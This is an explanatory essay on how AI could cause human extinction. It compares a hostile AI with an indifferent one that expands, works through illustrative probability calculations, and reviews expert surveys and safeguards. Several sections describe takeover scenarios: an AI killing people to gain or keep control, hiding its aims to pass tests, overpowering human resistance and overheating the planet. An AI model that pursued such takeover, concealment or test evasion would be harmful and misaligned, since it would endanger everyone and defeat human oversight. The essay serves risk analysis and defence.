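The first is impatience. Suppose an AI values any result 10 per cent less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay then reduces the value of everything it hopes to achieve by nearly 1 per cent, about 500 million times the loss for a perfectly patient AI. Few slight preferences would outweigh that loss. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would be less likely to attempt a takeover, because the results would be worth much less to it by the time it succeeded, and more likely to accept a deal with people.

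A race between AIs could have the same effect. Suppose two AIs with equal industries both double their factories every month, and one of them stops for a month to build shelters. Its rival then has twice as many factories, and its own share of the total has fallen from a half to a third. If both had stopped, each would have kept its half and lost only one part in 60 billion of what it could eventually reach. Even if both preferred people to live, they might not dare to stop. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same trap for firms and governments.

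Finally, an AI that would prefer to spare people might never get round to it. People and organisations are very bad at looking after minor priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these require few resources. A company may sincerely prefer not to crush a particular beetle on its building site, and crush it anyway because nobody had the job of checking. Greenblatt thinks such neglect by an AI is plausible but unlikely, since AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better organised than people.

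Yudkowsky argues that an indifferent AI's modest ambitions would not be enough to save people. If the AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would call it a failure and build another. Greenblatt similarly argues that if several AIs share power after a takeover, one that wants to expand quickly is enough to cause rapid expansion, unless the others agree to restrain it or fight it.

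### Killing to gain control

An AI could also kill people in order to take over, or to keep control afterwards. Greenblatt cannot say whether this would kill most people or almost nobody. Like Christiano, he expects a weaker AI to kill more people.

Some readers of the notes think he underestimates this danger. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from sabotage, missiles or a rival AI, and it could end all of them by killing everyone. The leaders of a human coup have reasons to limit the killing because they want a population to rule, but an AI that can run its own factories would not need one.

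Greenblatt replies that mass killing could provoke a much stronger response, while an AI that gained control gradually might never need to take that risk. He also asks whether killing 90 per cent of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30 per cent. This question is especially relevant to extinction because the last people to die would be the least threatening. The inhabitants of a remote island, for example, cannot build a superintelligence. Killing for control therefore explains billions of deaths better than it explains the death of everyone, unless the AI thinks that killing everyone is easier than deciding who is harmless.

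### Would people fight back?

In 2026, Levin challenged this part of Greenblatt's work. Levin argued that people would resist desperately if the oceans were about to boil, and that either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

Levin thinks billions could die incidentally only if two unlikely things were true. People would have to lose all their power almost instantly. The AI would also have to care about them enough to take over without bloodshed, even though that would probably be harder, but too little to mind killing billions afterwards.

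Levin also expects human defences to fail suddenly. During an epidemic, hospitals keep deaths down until there are too many patients, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the army itself is beaten. Levin therefore thinks AI will probably kill either relatively few people or practically everyone. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

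Levin's overall figures are:

- 29 per cent for extinction, or for a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo;
- 8 per cent for a superintelligence killing more than 1 but less than 99 per cent of people;
- 63 per cent for it killing less than 1 per cent.

These are not comparable with Greenblatt's as they stand. Levin also says that, given a takeover, about 89 per cent of people would die on average, but the three figures together imply an average of only about a third. They do fit if the 63 per cent represents futures without a takeover. The chance of a takeover is then 29 + 8, or 37 per cent, and if the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average, the share who die given a takeover is

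(29 + 0.5 × 8) / 37 = 0.89

Read this way, Levin's figures imply a 78 per cent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant, given a takeover. That is far above Greenblatt's 25 per cent for extinction, but it is only an upper limit on the chance of extinction because it includes futures in which a few people survive. Levin's figures, like Greenblatt's, are personal judgements.

Levin is surely right that people would resist if they could see what was happening. But the AI could defeat them without exterminating them. Greenblatt's estimate applies once the AI already has effectively all power. If guarding takes as few resources as the participant in Soares's discussion claimed, such an AI could keep people away from its power stations without killing many of them, and carry on heating the planet. The resisters would die of the heat like everyone else. Levin's dilemma is more convincing before the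 takeover is complete, while people can still do the AI serious damage.

If Levin is right about that earlier period, an AI might begin with no interest in people, start an expansion that threatens their lives, and then decide to kill them because they fight back. Extinction could then require an AI that pursues it, even if the AI had no such aim at the start. The same is true of Bostrom's example of the AI that calculates pi, but here people's resistance would have provoked the pursuit. Remaining passive would not save them, because the expansion would continue.

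Even then, the AI might not pursue extinction itself. It might destroy every army and choose to leave a few fishing villages alone, but the villagers would still die if the seas kept warming. The AI would then have killed most people deliberately and the last ones as a side effect.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh people's lives against galaxies at all. He argues that when today's AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence might turn on humanity in a similar state, even at great risk to itself. This would be an especially senseless form of pursuit, and Christiano's argument that sparing people would take few resources would not apply. But an AI this irrational might also be worse at planning and finishing a campaign that had to reach every inhabited place on Earth.

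### Where the survivors could go

Whether it would take a pursuer to kill the last survivors depends on what killed everyone else. Suppose a sudden catastrophe hits 1,000 isolated communities, and each has a 1 per cent chance of surviving. One might survive because it shut itself off in time, another because it had stored enough food, and a third by luck. If their chances are independent in this way, the probability that all 1,000 die is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But if the same condition decides the fate of them all, such as whether the air is cool enough to live in, that probability is 99 per cent.

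Each community faces the same odds in both cases. The extra danger comes entirely from the communities surviving or dying together. This is why Levin's comparison with airliners works better for some disasters than for others. Passengers on the same aircraft crash together, but humanity is spread over thousands of places. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people, the kind of intermediate result that Levin considers unlikely from a superintelligence.

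A single catastrophe also ends, and those who live through it can then come out of hiding, plant crops and look for one another. A pursuer prevents this recovery by coming back. If it found and destroyed half of the remaining communities every year, about one of the 1,000 would be left after ten years, and the chance that any would survive twenty years would be about one in a thousand.

Loss of habitat can kill the last survivors without anything searching for them. In the waste-heat calculation, the polar regions could shelter people at first, but they too would become unbearable if growth continued. People could hold out longer in shelters they built, if they had power, spare parts and food. They would have to keep up these supplies on a planet whose resources the AI controlled, and the AI might dig up the ground under a shelter to get metal.

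The pursuer view is therefore more convincing for sudden, brief disasters than for changes that continue everywhere until somebody stops them. An AI might still stop expanding in time for some people to survive, for reasons that had nothing to do with them.

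## How the distinction changes a risk assessment

Analysts who disagree about whether extinction requires intent will start their estimates of extinction risk from different events. The first of RAND's four requirements is an AI with the objective of causing extinction, whereas Soares would start with an AI that gives human survival no weight. Even if the analysts agreed about every later step, their estimates would differ.

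### A worked example

The figures here are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that extinction requires four steps, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened:

1. An AI system aims at extinction: 0.1.
2. It gains enough control over physical systems to threaten everyone: 0.3.
3. People fail to stop it in time: 0.5.
4. The last survivors die too: 0.4.

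The chance of extinction is then

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. A second analyst replaces the first step with "an AI system gives human survival no weight and expands", and puts its probability at 0.5. With the other steps unchanged, the product is 0.03, or 3 per cent. She also allows a 0.01 chance that competition and dependence end the species with no agent aiming at anything dangerous. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to extinction is

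1 − (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0397

or about 4 per cent, more than six times the original figure. Redefining the first step accounts for a fivefold increase, and the extra route accounts for the rest. The two analysts could have exactly the same evidence about how powerful AI will become and how well people will defend themselves.

However, the second analyst should have reconsidered the later steps too. An AI that aims at extinction will go after the survivors, while an indifferent one kills them only if its expansion reaches them. If she lowers the last step from 0.4 to 0.1 for this reason, her 3 per cent falls to 0.75 per cent, barely above the first analyst's figure. If she expects the expansion to make the whole planet uninhabitable, she might raise the last step to 0.9 and get 6.75 per cent. The third step may also change, because an AI with a hostile plan has to hide it, whereas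 people may tolerate an expansion they can see and profit from.

### Counting twice and leaving steps out

An AI that gives people no weight may decide to kill them as a precaution, and it then belongs to both of the first two routes. Adding the three routes to get 4.6 per cent would count such an AI twice. If every AI that aimed at extinction were of this kind, the 3 per cent would already include the 0.6 per cent.

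Long lists of risks make it easier to count the same risk more than once. Suppose rival firms race to deploy an AI that is indifferent to people, its developers lose control of it, and its factories overheat the planet. An analyst with separate entries for competition, indifference and loss of control could count this chain of events three times, turning a 3 per cent risk into 9 per cent. Greenblatt's breakdown avoids the problem by counting deaths from a takeover only where industrial expansion has not already killed everyone.

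Assessors may also make the opposite mistake and leave out steps that still apply. If an AI need not aim at extinction, only the first step changes. For extinction to happen, the AI still needs power, people still have to fail to stop it, and the last survivors still have to die.

| Calculation | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| An AI aims at extinction, all four steps | 0.6 per cent |
| An AI gives survival no weight and expands, same later steps | 3 per cent |
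| The same, plus an independent route with no agent | 4.0 per cent |
| Indifference and expansion, last step lowered to 0.1 | 0.75 per cent |
| Indifference and expansion, last step raised to 0.9 | 6.75 per cent |
| All three routes simply added | 4.6 per cent |
| Indifference and expansion, last step left out | 7.5 per cent |
| Indifference and expansion, second and last steps left out | 25 per cent |

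In this example, leaving out steps distorts the answer far more than counting a route twice. Whether the routes are independent matters even less, because the combined probability of a 3 per cent route and a 1 per cent route is always between 3 and 4 per cent.

### Pathways, barriers and recovery

Engineers use failure-mode analysis to work out how a machine could fail and what would follow. In the standard version, they score each failure by how often it is likely to happen and how easily someone could detect it. Sienicki and Sienicki published a looser version for AI in October 2026, in which they assign no scores and decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

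They distinguish four ways for trouble to start: an AI acting on aims its developers did not intend, a person using AI to do harm, a badly run organisation, and competition that pushes developers to take risks. None of these requires a hostile AI, and in the second case the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants.

For a sudden disaster, they then trace a sequence in which the AI has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, people fail to intervene, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and whatever might have preserved or restored it fails too. Each step needs its own evidence. A safeguard that blocks one step reduces the risk from that pathway, but may do nothing about another pathway that avoids that step.

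Part of their method is a formula that applies to extinction as well as to other permanent disasters. If *C* is a civilisation-wide catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids extinction after one, then

P(extinction) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(extinction without C)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1, *Q* is 0.8, and the chance of extinction without any catastrophe is 0.01. The total chance of extinction is 0.02 + 0.01, or 3 per cent. Someone who considered only catastrophes would report 2 per cent, because they would leave out the last term, which covers possibilities such as a long decline in births.

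Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the same institutions may be responsible for both prevention and recovery. If so, an analyst who multiplies the two probabilities of failure may underestimate the risk. If prevention and recovery each had a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail one time in a hundred. But if a single government ran both, and its collapse usually caused either to fail, both might fail nearly one time in ten. Additional safeguards can therefore provide less protection than their number suggests when they depend on the same institution.

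They also compare what AI can do with people's capacity to control it, and call the difference the capability–control gap. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so they treat the gap as shorthand and accept that even a widening gap would not prove that control was inadequate. This is more honest than making up a measurement. But a government with a limited budget has to decide which pathway to work on first, and an analysis without probabilities does not help it choose.

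### Whose intent counts?

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, which stands for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI, had already sorted risks by intent and responsibility. They borrowed their method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start with a disaster and divide its possible causes until they have covered every case. Their tree has six endings:

| Type of risk | What distinguishes it |
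|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable for the technology |
| "Bigger than expected" | The creators did not expect a major effect on society |
| "Worse than expected" | The creators expected a major effect, but not a substantial risk |
| Wilful indifference | The creators expected harm and accepted it as a side effect |
| Criminal weaponisation | The creators meant to do harm and were not acting for a state |
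| State weaponisation | The creators meant to do harm and were acting for a state |

Intent in this table means the intent of the people who make the AI. If an AI pursued extinction against its creators' wishes, Critch and Russell would classify the risk by what the creators had expected, probably as "worse than expected". Their "wilful indifference" refers to a company that keeps selling a product it knows is harmful, not to an AI that is indifferent to people. Two analysts could therefore agree that an AI's creators did not intend a disaster and still disagree about whether the AI had pursued it.

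Critch and Russell's *TASRA* covers a much wider range of harm than extinction. One of its stories is about an email assistant that makes its users anxious and distrustful. Critch and Tsimerman, whose later taxonomy sorts events by who intended to kill, note that *TASRA* does not explicitly consider omnicide.

The story most relevant to extinction describes what Critch and Russell call a "production web". Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions and gradually replaces them. Firms that insist on keeping human workers fall behind. For some years nearly everybody benefits, because goods become cheaper and many people who lose their jobs receive enough money to retire. Automated firms in mining, construction, transport, energy and manufacturing then find it quickest to trade with one another, until together they can operate without people. They keep using up farmland, drinking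 water and even oxygen after this begins to endanger human life.

By then people depend on the firms for food and other necessities. In the best ending, they shut the firms down and endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst, they lose a war against the firms or die before they can organise a defence. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of some ants on acacia trees. These ants have lost the ability to digest any other food, so they have to protect the trees.

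Nobody in the story aims at extinction. Each firm pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status that it learned from human managers, and this objective no longer leads it to look after people. The story therefore fits two routes in the worked example: indifference combined with expansion, and change with no agent behind it. An analyst could put it under either but should count it only once.

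The "flash crash" of 2010 is a small real example of automated systems doing harm that none of their owners planned. Trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash is good evidence that harm can arise this way, but its quick reversal also shows how much would have to change before such harm became permanent.

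### What the surveys measure

Many people take their estimate of the risk from surveys, and most of the best-known surveys combine extinction with other outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Each participant answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version was about future AI advances in general, another limited the cause to people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. Between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance above 10 per cent.

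AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the general version. The 2023 median was 5 per cent. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers and analysed answers from 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places AI Impacts used to compile its list.

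The estimates also vary widely around the median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

Researchers can give the same answer to this question while holding very different beliefs about extinction. Suppose two researchers both answer 10 per cent. One thinks that nine in ten of the futures she is counting would leave people alive but powerless, so she puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent. The other thinks that an AI powerful enough to take over would nearly always kill everyone, so he puts it at 9 per cent. A researcher who believes that only an agent pursuing extinction could cause it might also answer 10 per cent, because people could be disempowered without such an agent.

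Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were asked about extinction separately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the results from The Economist.

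| Who answered, and when | What would have to happen | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5 per cent |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10 per cent |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 12 per cent |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3 per cent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2.1 per cent |
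| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |

If every extinction is also a catastrophe, these medians suggest that the AI experts thought a catastrophe had about a one in four chance of ending in extinction, and the superforecasters a little less than one in five. The inference is rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Still, both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The tournament took place earlier than the AI Impacts surveys and involved different people, so the difference between 3 and 10 per cent is not due to wording alone.

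Other studies use still broader outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people sceptical about the danger and 11 concerned about it. The project counted large falls in population and very low well-being as bad outcomes, as well as extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 forecasters considered a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says that the institute's questions in late spring included one about AI killing at least a tenth of the world's population, which could still leave about 7.5 billion people alive.

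*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold, counting a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars as catastrophic. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. These 18 probabilities add up to more than 180 per cent, so their sum cannot be the overall probability of catastrophe. The outcomes can happen together, and a single event might count under several headings.

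Some individuals have given figures for extinction in the strict sense. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his time frame as "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its main text, which could be several years longer. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report on interviews published by Palisade Research, gives about 50 per cent for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least 10 per cent for Neel Nanda. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

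Small changes in a question's wording can change people's estimates even when the outcome they are forecasting stays the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the event, compared with 16.2 per cent among researchers who answered a similar AI Impacts question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and its question referred to "unimpeded" development. A forecaster who expects governments to step in could reasonably give a much lower figure when the question does not rule that out. One reader of Hanania's article suspects that some optimistic forecasts already assume strict regulation. If so, it would be a mistake to use them to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

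Survey answers can be inconsistent even about less emotional subjects. In the December 2024 round, researchers estimated an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not estimate an even chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts specifically for how it frames its extinction question.

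More answers to the same question would not solve this problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, which includes discussions of these surveys, so their agreement with researchers is not independent evidence. But each model also had to name the most likely primary cause. Surveys of people would be more useful if they also asked for the primary cause and asked about extinction, collapse and disempowerment separately.

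### Warning signs and remedies

An analyst who expects a pursuer will recommend tests for harmful aims. The warning signs would include an AI that hides its plans, or one that chooses to harm people whenever this helps it finish a task. An imperfect objective is a warning sign if people would find its highest-scoring plan unacceptable. Imperfection alone is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki show that two scoring systems can assign different numbers to every plan and still rank the plans identically, just as the warmer of two days has the higher temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Testers can check whether the highest-scoring plan is acceptable without deciding whether the AI dislikes anyone, so a good test could catch some indifferent systems as well as hostile ones.

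Such tests have two serious gaps. An AI like Bostrom's pi-calculating AI could pass every test while people were still useful to it. The tests also protect little against a person who wants extinction, because a perfectly obedient AI might help that person.

Limits on access and resources protect against more pathways. Whatever an AI's aim, it cannot threaten everyone without controlling machinery, energy or other physical systems. In the worked example, if strict limits halved the probability of the second step from 0.3 to 0.15, the combined risk from indifference and from the route with no agent would fall from 4.0 to about 2.5 per cent. A perfect test that eliminated every AI that aimed at extinction would reduce the risk only to about 3.4 per cent, assuming all of these AIs were also indifferent to people. Limits would be much less effective if developers could not enforce them against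 a system cleverer than themselves, which is a premise of the Extinction-level Goodhart's Law.

Limits on each system or company may also miss harm that many of them cause together. Critch and Russell give the example of a chatbot that suggests a lunchtime walk in Central Park. This is good advice for one person, but if a million copies give it to a million people, the park becomes unbearably crowded. They therefore think that AI systems should take account of how many copies are running, and that companies might have to report how much computing power they use. They also want an institution that can see how automated systems interact across the world, since each firm in a production web could pass its own audit.

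The earliest signs of a change with no agent behind it would be economic. Automated firms might sell more and more of their output to one another, or farmland might go to machines while food took up a growing share of poor households' income. Laws that reserve enough land, water and energy for people would address this danger directly. They would do little against an AI that had already taken over, and nothing against one that was hunting people. They might help after an unrelated disaster, if the reserved farms were spread widely enough for some to survive.

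People's control over institutions affects nearly every pathway, because it determines whether they can stop a harmful process of any kind. A useful measure would be how many people would go hungry or lose electricity if the automated part of the economy shut down tomorrow. If that number kept rising, a shutdown would become harder to order, even if it were still technically possible. Governments could keep the number down by maintaining some farms, power stations and supply routes that people can run without AI, but this would reduce economic output every year.

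Refuges, such as remote or underground communities with their own supplies, affect only the last step. They would be most likely to survive a sudden disaster that eventually ended, and much less likely to survive a pursuer or a lasting change. They would not help against a long decline in births unless their residents kept having children.

| Measure | An AI that pursues extinction | An indifferent AI that expands | Change with no agent behind it |
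|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for harmful aims | Strong, if the AI cannot hide its aims | Some, if the test involves harm to people | Little |
| Limits on access and resources | Strong, while people can enforce them | Strong, while people can enforce them | Some, if the limits cover the whole economy |
| Protected food and land | Little | Some, before a takeover | Strong, while the law holds |
| Human hold on institutions | Some, before a takeover | Strong, before a takeover | Strong |
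| Refuges | Some delay | Little, if the whole planet changes | Little |

In his Scientific American article about the RAND study, Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on chemicals that heat the planet, and better monitoring for pandemics. These measures would reduce the danger from a human attacker, an AI or an accident, and would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone. But they deal with hazards that already exist, so they would not prevent people from losing their farmland to machines. Vermeer also supports AI safety research because it can prevent smaller and more certain harms, but he opposes stopping AI development altogether because people would lose its benefits.

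Official documents have often divided the risks in other ways. According to Critch and Russell, the 2022 first draft of an AI risk framework by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguished harm to individuals, to society and to systems such as global supply chains. That division depends on who or what is harmed, not on anyone's intent. Critch and Tsimerman say that the January 2025 edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* considered AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks, as well as loss of control. Unlike such attacks, loss of control can happen without a person who intends harm.

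In the *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* study, the experts also estimated the risks in a future where people take practical steps to reduce them. They still gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. At least the last two are slow changes in society that no test of an individual AI would detect. The result is not an estimate of extinction risk, because the study set a low threshold for a catastrophe, but it is a reason not to put all the effort into testing models.

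### Can anyone test such a broad claim?

It is hard to say what would count as evidence against a claim about AI risk once it covers hostile systems, indifferent ones, careless companies and slow economic change. If AI systems behave well for ten years, a believer can say that the systems are hiding their aims or that people are quietly losing power. Adding a route can raise the total probability but never lower it, so an analyst can get a higher figure by thinking of more routes. Critch and Russell themselves point out that a list covering every possibility may still be useless, since an analyst could sort all disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month and would learn nothing.

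The best reply is to break the claim into parts and test those. Sienicki and Sienicki look for measurable intermediate quantities. The production web, for example, implies that automated firms will come to trade mainly with one another and that governments will find them increasingly hard to close. If most of the economy became automated and neither happened, this route would look much less likely. The argument from indifference implies that capable systems will take far more resources than their tasks require when nothing prevents them. Researchers can test this with limited systems, and a long run of negative results should lower the second analyst's estimate of 0.5.

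Forecasters can also record predictions about such intermediate events. According to Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute collects specific predictions about AI and later measures their accuracy. A good record over two or three years would be some reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about the early steps.

The later steps are much harder to test. No safe experiment could establish whether the last survivors would die after a takeover, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. Analysts have to rely on calculations about heat, food and shelter, and on comparisons with other species. They can still make the estimate easier to check by giving each step its own figure and stating in advance which observations would change it.
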